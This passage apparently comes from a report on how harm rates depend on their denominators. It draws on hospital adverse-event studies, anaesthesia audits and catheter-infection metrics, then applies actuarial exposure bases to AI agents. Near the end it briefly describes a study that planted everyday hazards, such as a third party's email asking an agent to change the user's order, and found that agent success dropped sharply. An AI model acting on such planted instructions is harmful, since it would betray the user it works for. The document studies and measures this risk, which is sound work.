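Such reversals also happen within a single study. *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico Using the Institute for Healthcare Improvement* (Gutierrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2026) searched the records of 3,354 adult admissions to three hospitals in the state of San Luis Potosí. One physician reviewed all of them, so differences between reviewers cannot explain the results. The last row below comes from the conversion formula.

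| | Hospital A (public, teaching) | Hospital B (public, non-teaching) | Hospital C (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions reviewed | 1,587 | 754 | 1,013 |
| Adverse events | 823 | 471 | 485 |
| Share harmed | 34.2% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Events per 100 admissions | 51.8 | 62.5 | 47.9 |
| Events per 1,000 patient-days | 57.5 | 86.9 | 103.2 |
| Implied mean stay | 9.0 days | 7.2 days | 4.6 days |

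Hospital C has the fewest harms per admission and the most per patient-day. Its patients had almost twice as many harms per day as those in Hospital A but stayed about half as long. According to the paper's text, patients stayed longer in C than in B, but its tables contradict this. The median stays in the tables are 9 days in A, 7 in B and 5 in C for harmed patients, and 4, 4 and 3 for unharmed patients.

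Whether C is a safe hospital depends on why its patients leave so soon. If it treats the same illnesses in half the time, its patients benefit from the shorter stay, and the rate per patient-day makes C look less safe than it is. If its patients are simply less ill, the low rate per admission doesn't show that its care is safer. Less severe illness seems to be at least part of the reason, since 3% of C's patients died, compared with 9% of A's and 12% of B's.

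One kind of injury also accounts for much of the high rate per patient-day in C. Problems with intravenous lines, the thin tubes through which patients receive fluids and drugs, make up 41% of the adverse events in C and 35% in B, but only 7% in A. Without them, the three hospitals have similar rates, at about 54 harms per 1,000 patient-days in A, 56 in B and 61 in C. Gutierrez-Mendoza and colleagues suggest that staff in A may document these injuries less thoroughly. If so, C has the highest rate partly because its staff keep better notes.

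A hospital could lower its rate per patient-day without preventing any injuries, by keeping patients longer. If C had caused the same injuries but kept every patient for nine days, as A did, its rate would have been about 53 per 1,000 patient-days, the lowest of the three. The extra days would have to pass without harm, which is not very likely, though late days in hospital are often less eventful than early ones.

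### What adding up patient-days assumes

People and time are interchangeable in a person-time denominator. CTSpedia's *Incidence Rate Using Person-Time* notes that following 100 people for two years gives the same denominator as following 200 people for one year. Similarly, 1,000 hospital patients who stay one day and 100 who stay ten days both contribute 1,000 patient-days. Counting these groups as equally exposed is correct only if the first day of a stay carries the same risk as the tenth.

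Statisticians call this assumption a constant hazard. The hazard is the chance of harm in the next short interval if none has occurred so far (the term is unrelated to the OECD's "AI hazard"). Any rate per hour, including one for AI agents, rests on the same assumption.

If the risk of harm changes during a stay, the rate per patient-day depends on how long patients stay. Suppose surgery and new prescriptions make the first day riskier, with 10 harms per 100 patients, compared with 2 per 100 on each later day.

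| | 1,000 patients for one day | 100 patients for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Harms on the first day | 100 | 10 |
| Harms on later days | 0 | 18 |
| Events per 1,000 patient-days | 100 | 28 |
| Events per 100 admissions | 10 | 28 |

Care is equally safe in both groups on any given day of the stay, but the short-stay group looks more than three times as dangerous per patient-day, and the long-stay group nearly three times as dangerous per admission. The Mexican hospitals could differ in the same way even if their quality of care were the same.

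A constant hazard matters even more to someone who wants to turn a rate into a personal risk. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, a paper on measuring harm in drug trials, explains that events divided by patient-time estimate the hazard, not the probability of harm. Converting one into the other requires the hazard to stay the same throughout:

**chance of at least one harm = 1 − e^(−hazard × days)**

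In the invented ward, the hazard would be 0.08 per day. For a five-day stay, the formula gives 33% as the share of patients harmed, but the true share was 30%. The formula's figure is too high here because it treats harms as randomly distributed among patients, whereas in the ward they were concentrated in fewer patients, some of whom had two or three.

The error can be much larger. A patient expecting a ten-day stay might take the table's rate for the short-stay group, 100 per 1,000 patient-days, and calculate a 63% chance of harm. If the risk is 10% on the first day and 2% on each of the other nine, the real chance is 25%. *The Number Needed to Treat* gives an example with a larger error, from an invented one-year drug trial. Rates per patient-year suggested that doctors would need to treat five patients for a year to prevent one case of liver failure. The proper method, which accounts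 for when each case occurred, gave 77.

Real hospital stays do not seem to carry a constant risk either. Hauck and Zhao (2011), in *How dangerous is a day in hospital?*, used a statistical model to estimate the daily risk for a typical patient. Their data came from public hospitals in Australia, and Patient Safety Solutions' *How Dangerous is a Day in the Hospital?* summarises the results:

| Harm | Risk over an average stay | Added by each extra night |
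|---|---|---|
| Infection | 17.6% | 1.6 percentage points |
| Adverse drug reaction | 5.5% | 0.5 points |
| Pressure ulcer | 3.1% | 0.5 points |

If every night carried the same risk, dividing the middle column by the last would give roughly the average length of stay. The result is 11 nights for infections and drug reactions but 6 for pressure ulcers. The same patients can't have had two different average lengths of stay, so the risk per night was probably not constant for all three harms.

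The gap has two likely explanations. If the average stay was about 6 nights or shorter, many of the infections and drug reactions came from something that happens once, such as an operation, and had little to do with the length of the stay. If the average was closer to 11 nights, pressure ulcers became more likely as the stay went on. This test is rough because the published figures are rounded and come from a model, but rounding alone would not explain the gap.

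Eggenschwiler and colleagues' comparison of studies also fits poorly with a constant daily risk, which should have produced much more harm per admission in studies with longer stays. Studies with an average stay above five days found 42.9 harms per 100 admissions, and those with shorter stays found 40.8. This is weak evidence, because the studies differed in many other ways and both estimates are imprecise.

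The time limit on record review could also produce this pattern. Griffin and Resar allow reviewers 20 minutes per record, regardless of length, and accept that they will miss some events in the longest ones. A 30-day stay then adds all its days to the denominator but only some of its harms to the numerator. The measured rate per patient-day would therefore fall as stays became longer, even if the true hazard stayed the same.

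The statistician Helena Chmura Kraemer objects to this kind of rate more generally, arguing in *Events per person-time (incidence rate)* that findings based on it often fail to replicate. This can happen when the hazard changes over time. Two teams could study identical care and get different rates because one followed patients for a week and the other for a month.

Some time-based rates are still useful. In *Limitations of the incidence density ratio as approximation of the hazard ratio*, Bender and Beckmann (2019) used simulations to test how well a ratio of two such rates reflects the real difference in hazard. They were concerned about cases where the hazard changes over time and one group is followed for longer than the other. Unequal follow-up is a problem when comparing hospitals A and C, but usually not when comparing a ward with itself from month to month. This supports Griffin and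 Resar's advice to track harm per 1,000 patient-days.

### When harm lengthens the stay

Harm can also add patient-days to the denominator. An infected patient stays in hospital longer for treatment, and each extra day counts as exposure. In the Swedish orthopaedic study, patients with an adverse event stayed 12.2 days on average, compared with 6.1 for those without one.

The study recorded 950 adverse events in 4,994 admissions, 733 of which involved harm, over about 35,000 patient-days. If the harmed patients' stays had averaged 6.1 days, like everyone else's, the total would have been about 30,500 patient-days, and the rate would have been 31 per 1,000 instead of 27. The worse the consequences of an injury, the more days it adds and the lower the rate becomes, so a hospital that treated its complications faster would have a higher rate.

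The true effect is probably smaller, because long stays also give harm more time to happen. In the Mexican study, each additional day in hospital was associated with 13% higher odds of an adverse event, after adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors. That figure is ambiguous too, because harm can also lengthen a stay. Rutberg and colleagues nonetheless attribute the whole difference of 6.1 days to harm when they estimate that adverse events add 116,000 hospital days a year in Swedish orthopaedics, so their estimate is better read as an upper limit.

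*The impact of adverse events in the intensive care unit* reports a median hospital stay of 52 days for patients with an adverse event and 19 for those without (the text reverses these two numbers, as its other figures show). The harmed patients might have been sicker to begin with, so the researchers adjusted for age, severity of illness, other diseases and time in hospital before intensive care. They estimated that the same patients would have stayed 21 days without the harm, which leaves 31 extra days. Sickness at the start therefore explains little of the difference. But the adjustments don't account for the fact that patients who spend longer in intensive care have more chances to be harmed there.

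Epidemiologists can exclude the extra days an injury adds to a hospital stay by counting each patient's days only until the first harm. This requires a date for every injury, and the resulting rate leaves out repeat injuries. Dividing by admissions is simpler, since a prolonged stay is still one admission. But the extra days may bring further injuries, which raise the rate per admission.

Some harms do not occur on any patient-day. Rutberg and colleagues counted injuries found within 30 days after discharge, as well as earlier injuries that had caused the admission. A wound infection that appears at home is counted under the admission in which the surgeon operated, but the patient was not in hospital when it appeared. If a hospital sends its patients home early, more of these infections will appear after discharge. They still count in the numerator, but the hospital has fewer patient-days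 to divide them by. Eggenschwiler and colleagues found that 69% of the studies they reviewed did not report whether they included harms from before admission or after discharge, so readers often cannot tell how serious this mismatch is.

### Days that carry no risk

Some harms, by definition, can occur only during part of a hospital stay. *Hospital-Onset Bloodstream Infections Caused by Eight Sentinel Bacteria* (Nutman, Wullfhart and colleagues, 2022) counted 6,752 infections among adults in Israeli acute hospitals during 2018 and 2019. It included only infections that began on or after the fourth day in hospital, because a patient who falls ill sooner may have caught the infection before admission. A thousand one-day stays and a hundred ten-day stays both add up to 1,000 patient-days, but only the ten-day stays can include an infection of this kind.

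The average stay in Israel was 4 days, so most patients were never at risk. Nutman and colleagues calculated each rate twice, with the full denominator and with only the part at risk.

| Denominator | Everyone | Only those at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 2.84 per 1,000 | 8.66 per 1,000 |
| Patient-days | 6.88 per 10,000 | 9.63 per 10,000 |

Excluding stays of three days or less triples the rate per admission, because only about a third of admissions lasted longer. The rate per patient-day rises by only 40%, because each short stay contributes few days. For a harm that takes time to develop, patient-days are the safer choice when nobody has worked out which patients were at risk.

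The second correction may be too small. Nutman and colleagues say they counted only the days after the third, and their two corrected rates then imply that each long stay included about 9 such days, or 12 days in all. But if a third of patients stayed 12 days and the average for all patients was 4, the other two thirds would have stayed almost no time. The figure of 9.63 may therefore include the first three days of the long stays, in which case the true rate is higher.

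Even among the days at risk, infection is more likely later in the stay. On day 4, about 0.5 of every 1,000 patients still in hospital developed an infection. The figure rose to 1.5 by day 10 and levelled off at 1.75 from day 12. The rise may be due to longer exposure to catheters and procedures, or to healthier patients going home first. In either case, a hospital with many long stays will have more infections per day at risk than one with short stays, even if both are equally careful. Publishing the risk for each day of the stay, as Nutman and colleagues do, allows hospitals to be compared on the same day of stay.

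## Rates per procedure, dose and device-day

The Israeli infection figures left out patients whose stay was too short to put them at risk. For many harms, hospitals can narrow the denominator much further. Only a patient under general anaesthetic can wake up during it, and only a patient with a urinary catheter (a tube that drains the bladder) can get an infection from it. Hospitals therefore also divide harms by the number of procedures, doses, or days that patients had a device in place. Unlike patient-days, these denominators have the weakness that doctors and nurses decide who gets the procedure or device, so a hospital that avoids unnecessary ones shrinks its own denominator.

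### A year of cases, two days of anaesthetics

Hospital statistics in England list operations but do not show whether they involved an anaesthetic, so they cannot be used to count anaesthetics. The National Audit Projects, a series of studies by the Royal College of Anaesthetists, therefore collect the numerator and the denominator separately. Hospitals across the UK report every case of one rare complication for a year, and the projects estimate how many anaesthetics the hospitals gave from an activity survey covering a much shorter period.

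The fifth project studied accidental awareness, in which a patient under general anaesthetic becomes conscious and later remembers it. As Pandit, Cook and colleagues explain in *The NAP5 Activity Survey*, the coordinators in the hospitals were each assigned two consecutive days at random from one week in September 2013. Anaesthetists filled in a form for every patient they looked after on those days. The 20,400 forms then had to represent a whole year:

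**annual cases = forms × 3.5 × 50.59 ÷ 0.98**

Multiplying by 3.5 turns two days into a week, and 50.59 is the number of working weeks in 2013. Dividing by 0.98 allows for the 2% of cases that the typical hospital thought it had missed. Each form therefore represents about 181 patients. This scaling gave an estimate of 3.69 million cases a year, of which 2,766,600 were general anaesthetics.

Hospitals collected 300 reports of awareness over a year, and a panel judged 141 of them to be certain, probable or possible cases. *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, by Cook and Pandit, gives the resulting rate as 1 in 19,600 general anaesthetics. The two-day survey could not have produced this rate by itself, because it covered roughly 15,300 general anaesthetics, among which one would expect less than one case. Rare harms have to be collected over a long period, but two days are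 enough to count anaesthetics because they are so common.

A two-day survey is less reliable for small groups of patients. Twelve reports came from women who had a Caesarean section under general anaesthetic, out of an estimated 8,000 such operations a year, or 1 in 670. Those 8,000 operations correspond to only about 44 survey forms, so a few more or fewer on the survey days would have changed the rate noticeably. Cook and Pandit give a margin of error for the twelve reports (6 to 20) but none for the estimate of 8,000 operations.

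The survey also recorded which drugs each patient received, so the project could narrow the denominator further. Many patients receive a muscle relaxant, which paralyses them so that the surgeon can work. A paralysed patient who wakes up cannot move to alert anyone. There was one report of awareness per 8,200 anaesthetics with a muscle relaxant and one per 135,900 without. Because of this seventeenfold difference, the overall rate of 1 in 19,600 is a poor guide for either group.

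### Cardiac arrests under anaesthesia

The seventh project used the same design to study cardiac arrests around the time of an operation. Hospitals reported 939 cases in the year from June 2021, and the Royal College of Anaesthetists (2023) kept 881 after removing duplicates, unusable reports and cases that did not meet the definition. *The NAP7 Activity Survey*, by Kane, Soar and colleagues, provides the denominator of 2.71 million anaesthetics a year, scaled up from 24,172 anaesthetic cases at 352 hospital sites. *Perioperative cardiac arrest*, by Armstrong, Soar and colleagues, gives the rate as 3 per 10,000 anaesthetics, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 3.5. Dividing 881 by 2.71 million gives about 3.25 per 10,000, or roughly 1 in 3,100.

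The cardiac arrest count depends less on which reports are included than the awareness count does. Counting all 939 reports instead of 881 would raise the rate by less than 7%. In the awareness project, counting only the certain and probable cases gives 1 in 25,000, while counting everyone who asked to file a report gives about 1 in 6,000. Doctors seldom disagree about whether a patient's heart stopped, but they often have to rely on the patient's memory to judge whether the patient was awake.

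The two denominators, 2.77 million and 2.71 million, measure different things. The awareness project counted only general anaesthetics, because accidental awareness can happen only when a patient is meant to be unconscious. The cardiac arrest project counted all the work of anaesthetists, including sedation and pain relief in labour. On that broader definition, the 2013 total was 3.69 million. The 2021 survey also took place during the pandemic, when hospitals were performing fewer operations. It covered only November, so the estimate for the year depends on how typical that month was.

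### What happens when somebody asks the patients

Cook and Pandit call their result the incidence of patient reports, because a case was counted only if the patient told somebody and that person passed it on. Other researchers ask every patient directly, using the Brice interview, a short set of questions about the last thing the patient remembers before going to sleep, the first thing on waking, and anything in between. Studies that use this interview have fairly consistently found awareness in 1 or 2 of every 1,000 general anaesthetics.

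*Patient reported outcome of adult perioperative anaesthesia in the United Kingdom* (Walker, Bell and colleagues) used a version of these questions in hospitals across the country over two days in May 2014. Patients answered within 24 hours of surgery, and two assessors reviewed each possible case. The rate was 1 in 800 general anaesthetics, about 24 times the rate from reports. The study included 12,674 general anaesthetics, so the rate is based on only about 16 patients and is imprecise, but no plausible margin of error would explain a 24-fold difference.

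The study left out children and women giving birth, whereas the audit project included them. Without either group, the audit's rate would still be about 1 in 19,000, because children rarely reported awareness and women having Caesareans often did.

The wording of the questions also affects how much awareness is detected. *Detection method of intraoperative awareness* cites a comparison by Mashour that found five times as much awareness with the Brice questions as with a routine check the day after surgery. In the routine check, patients were asked only whether they were satisfied with their anaesthetic and, if not, what was wrong.

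Cook and Pandit compare their rate with a typical Brice result of about 1 in 600 and conclude that roughly one patient reports awareness for every 40 who experience it. Their figures give a ratio of 33, or a reporting probability of 3%, which is within the 2% to 8% that studies of hospital staff usually find. They also cite a survey in which more than 8,000 senior anaesthetists said how many new cases they had come across in 2011, which gave a rate of 1 in 15,000. The survey and the audit agree fairly well, but both depend on patients speaking up, so both could be too low for the same reason.

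The higher rate is not necessarily the correct one. Cook and Pandit suggest that a patient might stay silent because the experience was too trivial to mention or because it was too traumatic to bring up. One patient answered yes in a Brice interview but did not think the matter worth discussing, while some people who contacted the audit had avoided hospitals or anaesthetics for decades. Nobody knows how common each reason is. If most silent patients were untroubled, the two methods partly measure different things, and the lower figure may be closer to the rate of actual harm. If many were traumatised, the audit missed some of the worst cases.

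### Doses and opportunities for error

Researchers can measure medication errors per dose, a smaller unit of exposure than the procedure. Those who watch nurses give medicines usually count opportunities for error, meaning every dose given plus every dose ordered but not given. The omitted doses belong in the denominator because omissions count as errors. If doctors order 100 doses, and nurses omit 10 and give 9 of the other 90 incorrectly, there are 19 errors in 100 opportunities, or 19%. Dividing by the 90 doses given would raise the rate to 21%, and if nurses omitted every dose, the rate would be undefined because the denominator would be zero.

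In *Medication Errors Observed in 36 Health Care Facilities* (2002), Barker, Flynn and colleagues also reported errors in 19% of the doses observed in hospitals and nursing homes (605 of 3,216). Doses given at the wrong time made up 43% of the errors, and without them the rate is about 11%. Barker and colleagues judged only 7% of the errors to be potentially harmful, or slightly more than 1% of all doses. In 2013, Keers, Williams and colleagues reviewed 91 studies that used direct observation and found a median error rate of 19.6% with timing errors and 8.0% without them.

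Error rates and harm rates count different events. Bates, Boyle and colleagues measured both in *Relationship between Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (1995). Among 10,070 medication orders, they found 530 errors, or 5.3 per 100 orders, and 25 drug injuries, or 0.25 per 100 orders. Only 5 of the injuries resulted from an error. The other 20 involved no error, as when a patient reacts badly to a reasonably chosen drug.

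Fewer than 1% of the errors therefore led to an injury, and 20 of the 25 injuries involved no error, so they would have happened even if the hospital had eliminated every error. If it had halved its errors by preventing only harmless ones, such as late doses of a laxative, the number of injuries would not have changed. Errors are still worth counting because they are frequent enough to show quickly whether a new procedure works, but a fall in errors doesn't prove that patients are safer. The same would be true of an AI agent's mistaken actions if each action were treated like a dose.

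The two studies' error rates can't be compared directly, so they don't show which group of hospitals was more careful. A single order for a drug three times a day for five days leads to 15 doses, and a nurse can make a mistake with each one. Barker and colleagues also had observers watch the nurses, whereas Bates and colleagues relied on reports and record reviews.

Denominators for individual drugs also help to compare the drugs. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' sixth National Audit Project, on life-threatening allergic reactions, included a survey to estimate how often anaesthetists used each drug. These estimates help to distinguish a dangerous drug from one that causes many reactions only because anaesthetists use it often.

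### Infections per 1,000 catheter-days

A urinary catheter poses a risk of infection for as long as it stays in. Patel, Advani and colleagues (2023) call this duration the most important risk factor for infection in their US guideline, *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*. Counting catheters would ignore duration, as counting admissions does. Hospitals instead count device-days, here called catheter-days. One patient with a catheter for one day counts as one catheter-day.

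The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, sets the rules for measuring these infections in American hospitals. CDC's *Urinary Tract Infection* (2026) tells staff to count the patients on a ward who have a catheter at the same time every day and add up the counts for the month. The rate is then:

**infections per 1,000 catheter-days = infections ÷ catheter-days × 1,000**

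In 2023, US acute care hospitals reported more than 17,000 infections over 23 million catheter-days, or about 0.74 per 1,000 catheter-days. Some wards are allowed to count catheter-days on only one day a week and use software to estimate the monthly total, much as the anaesthetists estimated a year's total from two days. That day can't be a Saturday or Sunday, because evaluations found weekend counts to be the least accurate.

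### The catheter paradox

In *Reporting Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infections*, Wright, Kharasch and colleagues (2011) used both denominators to calculate infection rates before and after a programme to reduce catheter use at a group of US hospitals.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catheter-days per patient-day | 0.36 | 0.28 | −22% |
| Infections per 10,000 patient-days | 28.2 | 23.2 | −18% |
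| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 7.79 | 8.28 | +6% |

Patients had fewer infections, yet the usual measure, in the last row, got worse. The first row explains how both can be true. It is the utilisation ratio, the share of patient-days on which the patient had a catheter, and it connects the two rates:

**infections ÷ patient-days = (infections ÷ catheter-days) × (catheter-days ÷ patient-days)**

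The right-hand side needs a factor of ten because the rate per patient-day is given per 10,000 and the rate per catheter-day per 1,000. Before the programme, 7.79 × 0.36 × 10 gives 28.0, which differs from the reported 28.2 only because of rounding. After it, 8.28 × 0.28 × 10 gives 23.2, as reported. The rate per patient-day fell because catheter use dropped proportionally more than the rate per catheter-day rose.

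The formula does not explain why the rate per catheter-day rose. Patel and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that staff first remove the low-risk catheters, from patients who are recovering well and can manage without them. The remaining catheters are mostly in very ill patients, who often still need them and are the most likely to get an infection. The average risk per catheter-day therefore rises even if no individual patient is in more danger than before.

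The avoided catheters needed to be only about a fifth less risky than average to produce the whole rise in infections per catheter-day. The table shows that, for every 10,000 patient-days, the hospitals went from 3,600 catheter-days to 2,800 and from 28.2 infections to 23.2. If nothing else changed, the 800 avoided catheter-days would have brought 5 infections, or 6.3 per 1,000 catheter-days. That is below the original average of 7.8, so removing them raised the average for the rest.

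The rise may also have been due to chance, or to staff taking less care with the remaining catheters. If the true rate had stayed the same, a difference at least that large would still appear nearly half the time (p = 0.47), whereas the fall per patient-day was statistically significant (p = 0.02). But Wright and colleagues also compared individual nursing units and found that those with larger reductions in catheter use tended to have larger increases in the rate per catheter-day. This association was statistically significant and would be expected if staff were removing the safer catheters.

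CDC's current definition makes the paradox more likely. An infection counts as catheter-associated only if the catheter has been in place for more than two consecutive days. The first two days still count in the denominator, so a catheter removed on its second day adds two catheter-days but cannot add an infection. Avoiding such catheters therefore raises the rate, unless the hospital has no infections.

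A hospital could also lower its rate by using catheters that patients do not need. Suppose that, after the programme, staff had given unnecessary catheters to 500 extra patients for two days each. The hospital would have 3,800 catheter-days instead of 2,800 over the same 10,000 patient-days. With the same 23.2 infections, its rate would fall from 8.3 to 6.1 per 1,000 catheter-days. It would look safer than before the programme, despite the unnecessary catheters. Wright and colleagues warn of a milder version of this problem, in which the standard measure rewards hospitals that make no effort to reduce catheter use.

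Patel and colleagues advise that patient-days may be the better denominator where catheter use has fallen substantially or where the patients who still have catheters have a different level of risk, but they do not recommend abandoning catheter-days. A ward that uses a steady number of catheters and wants to know whether better insertion technique is working should still divide by catheter-days, because including patients without catheters would dilute the result.

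### Fewer tests, fewer infections

Neither denominator corrects for how hard the hospital looks for infections. Under CDC's definition, an infection normally counts only if the patient has a symptom, such as fever, and a urine culture grows enough bacteria. If no doctor orders a culture, the hospital usually has no infection to report.

Doctors can also find too many infections. Patients with catheters commonly have bacteria in their bladders without being ill. According to Patel and colleagues, 3% to 7% of catheterised patients acquire these bacteria each day. CDC's manual gives the same range as the daily risk of infection, but this must be a mistake, because it would mean 30 to 70 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, at least 40 times the rate implied by the manual's own national totals. Most of these patients have bacteria in their urine but no infection. If one of them develops a fever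 from pneumonia and a doctor orders a urine culture, the case can count as a catheter infection, because CDC does not let hospitals disregard a fever that has another cause.

Torres, Lyden and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping the urine culture*, studied the effects of making urine cultures harder to order at a 718-bed hospital in Nebraska. From April 2015, doctors could no longer request one directly. They had to record the patient's symptoms, and the laboratory then examined the urine under a microscope. It cultured the sample only if it found enough white blood cells, a sign of infection, and the sample did not look contaminated. Some patients, such as pregnant women, got a culture regardless.

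Urine cultures fell from 36.9 to 16.6 per 1,000 patient-days. Recorded infections fell by 40% per catheter-day and by 63% per patient-day. The two figures differ because catheter use fell by 39% over the same period (0.60 × 0.61 ≈ 0.37, a fall of 63%). The paper's abstract gives the fall in catheter use as 63%, which would not fit the other results.

The fall per patient-day therefore combines at least three changes. The hospital used fewer catheters, may have looked after them better, and did fewer of the tests that turn a fever into a recorded infection. The formula separates the first change but cannot divide the remaining 40% between the other two. The new ordering system was part of a wider programme that also trained nurses to insert catheters and reviewed every infection. Torres and colleagues mainly credit the restriction on cultures, because infections began to fall when it came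 in. That is plausible, but other parts of the programme had started only a few months earlier.

If fewer cultures were the main cause, many of the infections that disappeared from the count were probably harmless bacteria. Less testing would still have helped patients with such bacteria, who would presumably have received fewer unnecessary antibiotics. But some real infections may also have gone undetected. Torres and colleagues did not check whether more patients developed bloodstream infections, which untreated bladder infections can cause. They cite earlier studies in which hospitals reduced testing without seeing such an increase.

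The paradox appeared at the same hospital during the pandemic. Between April 2020 and June 2022, infections were 13% higher per catheter-day than in the previous five years but 6% lower per patient-day, while catheter use fell by another 17%. Neither change was statistically significant, but anyone shown only one rate would have misjudged the other.

### Narrow and broad denominators

A rate with a narrow denominator, such as catheter-days, measures how safely staff use a device or procedure, while one with a broad denominator, such as patient-days, also falls when they use it less often. Caesarean sections are an example from outside infection control. Pandit and colleagues estimate that UK hospitals performed about 91,600 Caesareans a year, roughly nine in ten of them without a general anaesthetic. The same 12 reports of awareness therefore give a rate of 1 in 670 for Caesareans under general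 anaesthetic but only about 1 in 7,600 for all Caesareans. The first figure matters to a woman about to be put to sleep, but a hospital needs the second to see how much awareness it prevents by using spinal injections instead.

Avoiding a procedure is not always good for the patient, though. Spinal injections have complications that do not appear in a count of awareness. A hospital that withheld catheters from patients who need them to empty their bladder would improve its infection rate per patient-day while harming those patients. Some hospitals use external devices that collect urine without a tube in the bladder. Infections in patients who have only these devices do not count as catheter infections, and US hospitals do not have to report them nationally. Patel and colleagues note that the share of urinary infections not associated with catheters is rising in some hospitals. Part of the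 apparent benefit of removing catheters may therefore come from infections that still happen but are no longer counted.

Broad denominators also make hospitals with sicker patients look less safe. A hospital with many patients in intensive care will need more catheters than one that mostly performs minor surgery, and will probably have more infections per patient-day even if its staff handle each catheter better. This matters less when a hospital compares its own rates over time, as long as its mix of patients stays roughly the same.

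Since the broad rate is the narrow rate multiplied by the utilisation ratio, publishing the narrow rate and the ratio separately gives readers more information than either rate alone. In *Beyond Infection*, Fakih, Gould and colleagues (2015) recommend the utilisation ratio as an additional measure of performance. The ratio is objective, hospitals already collect it, and it reflects harms that the infection rate leaves out. According to Patel and colleagues, patients with a urinary catheter are five times as likely to suffer a non-infectious complication, such as pain or an injury to the urethra, as an infection. Avoiding catheter use makes all of these harms less likely.

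Patel and colleagues suggest comparing a hospital's infections and catheter use with the levels predicted for a similar hospital, then reading the two results together. A hospital with few infections and high catheter use may be looking after its catheters well, but it may also be using many in low-risk patients or ordering few cultures. It should probably focus on using fewer catheters. A hospital with many infections and low catheter use may have only high-risk patients left on catheters, or it may be handling catheters carelessly or ordering too many cultures. It should focus on catheter care and more selective testing.

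Even together, the two measures do not show whether the patients who had catheters needed them. To find out, Patel and colleagues recommend checking a sample of wards and calculating the percentage of catheters in place without a good medical reason. They estimate that up to half of the patients who get a catheter in hospital may not need one.

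## Tasks and actions as denominators for AI agents

Insurers also need a unit of exposure to set their prices. A car insurer might charge per car-year, meaning one car insured for one year, and wants the number of car-years to rise and fall with the expected cost of claims. Actuaries, who price insurance, call this unit an exposure base. Their requirements for a good exposure base apply almost unchanged to the denominator of a harm rate.

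### Four tests for a denominator

If a denominator doubles and nothing else changes, expected harm should double too. Werner and Modlin explain this with home insurance in their actuarial textbook, *Ratemaking*. Insuring a house for two years should cost twice as much in claims as insuring it for one, so house-years are a good unit. House value is a worse unit, because a $200,000 house doesn't necessarily cost twice as much in claims as a $100,000 house. The units don't all have to be equally risky, so insurers can still charge more per year for the more expensive house.

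Even a good unit of exposure only approximates risk. Bouska (1989), in *Exposure Bases Revisited*, points out that a car has almost no chance of a collision in a locked garage but a much higher chance on a crowded street with a drunk driver. Car-months count time in both situations equally, so they are accurate only on average.

The units must also be countable from records. For insurance against injuries from faulty goods, the best unit would be the number of products in use, but most companies can't track that, so insurers use sales. According to Werner and Modlin, sales approximate use better for cups of coffee than for lawnmowers, which people keep using for years.

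The unit should also be hard to manipulate. Drivers who have to estimate their own mileage have a reason to understate it when each mile costs them money, which is one argument for insurers to charge by the car-year. A company that publishes its accident rate has a reason to count more units, because each one lowers the rate.

Finally, the unit should keep its meaning as conditions change. The Casualty Actuarial Society's textbook chapter *Ratemaking* (2001) gives the example of insurance for injured workers, which pays benefits tied to wages. Payroll keeps up with those benefits when wages rise, but the number of employees does not. Switching to a better unit later can make the old records unusable.

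AI use is changing fast enough to make this last test difficult. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025 incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years:

**(2 ÷ 4.5)² ≈ 0.20**

The result held up in the report's sensitivity tests. But the usage data include daily messages, spending and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and an agent that reasons for longer will use more tokens on the same task. Some of the growth in the denominator may therefore not reflect more opportunities for harm. The report describes the data as too noisy, and the period as too short, for strong conclusions.

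### Tasks

A task is the closest equivalent to a hospital admission for an AI agent. Harms per 1,000 tasks measures what someone about to delegate a task wants to know, which is how often similar tasks end badly. The number of tasks is also fairly hard to inflate, since it depends on what people ask for and not on how the agent does it.

The boundary between one task and the next is less obvious. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program, abandons two runs that get stuck, and succeeds on the third. That is one task but three runs, and the software normally records only the runs. Someone would have to read the requests to see that all three runs had the same aim.

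When an agent improves, harm per task can fall while harm per run stays the same. For example, an agent might complete 800 tasks in one run each and 200 tasks in three runs each, for a total of 1,400 runs. If 14 of those runs do harm, there are 10 harms per 1,000 runs and 14 per 1,000 tasks. If a new version completes every task on the first attempt but is just as dangerous in each run, users suffer 10 harms instead of 14, but the rate per run is still 10 per 1,000. A company could also lower its rate per run by restarting its agents more often, if the extra runs did harm less often than the others.

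Abandoned runs belong in the denominator too. Counting only completed tasks would exclude runs that users stopped because something was going wrong, along with any damage already done. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Most interruptions are probably harmless, since the most common reason was to add technical context or correct something. Still, the safe rule is to count every run, completed or not, just as researchers count a dose as an opportunity even when it was omitted.

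The bigger problem is that tasks vary so much in length. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but one turn in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes. A two-day task takes as much working time as 288 ten-minute tasks if the agent works throughout. Suppose an agent does only ten-minute tasks and causes one harm per 10,000 of them. If 1% of its tasks became two-day tasks and its rate of harm per minute stayed the same, its harms per task would almost quadruple.

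Tasks also change over time. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic compared users' tasks with freelance job postings and estimated that the value of a typical task had risen by about 25%. If the harm rate per task had stayed the same over those seven months, harm per dollar of work would have fallen by about a fifth.

Two tasks can differ in risk even when the instructions are identical. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 16 models the same tasks in a clean environment and in one with up to four everyday hazards, such as an acquaintance's email asking the agent to change the user's order, or an error message that left it unclear whether a purchase had gone through. The models averaged 69.5% of tasks completed in the clean environment and 31.3% with all the hazards present.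 GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93% of tasks on a single try in the clean environment, but only 44% with the hazards, even counting the best of four tries.

These are success rates, not harm rates, and Lia and Dipta planted the hazards. But the results suggest that a company's harm rate per task could rise sharply because its customers had connected their agents to messier inboxes.

### From one action to a whole task

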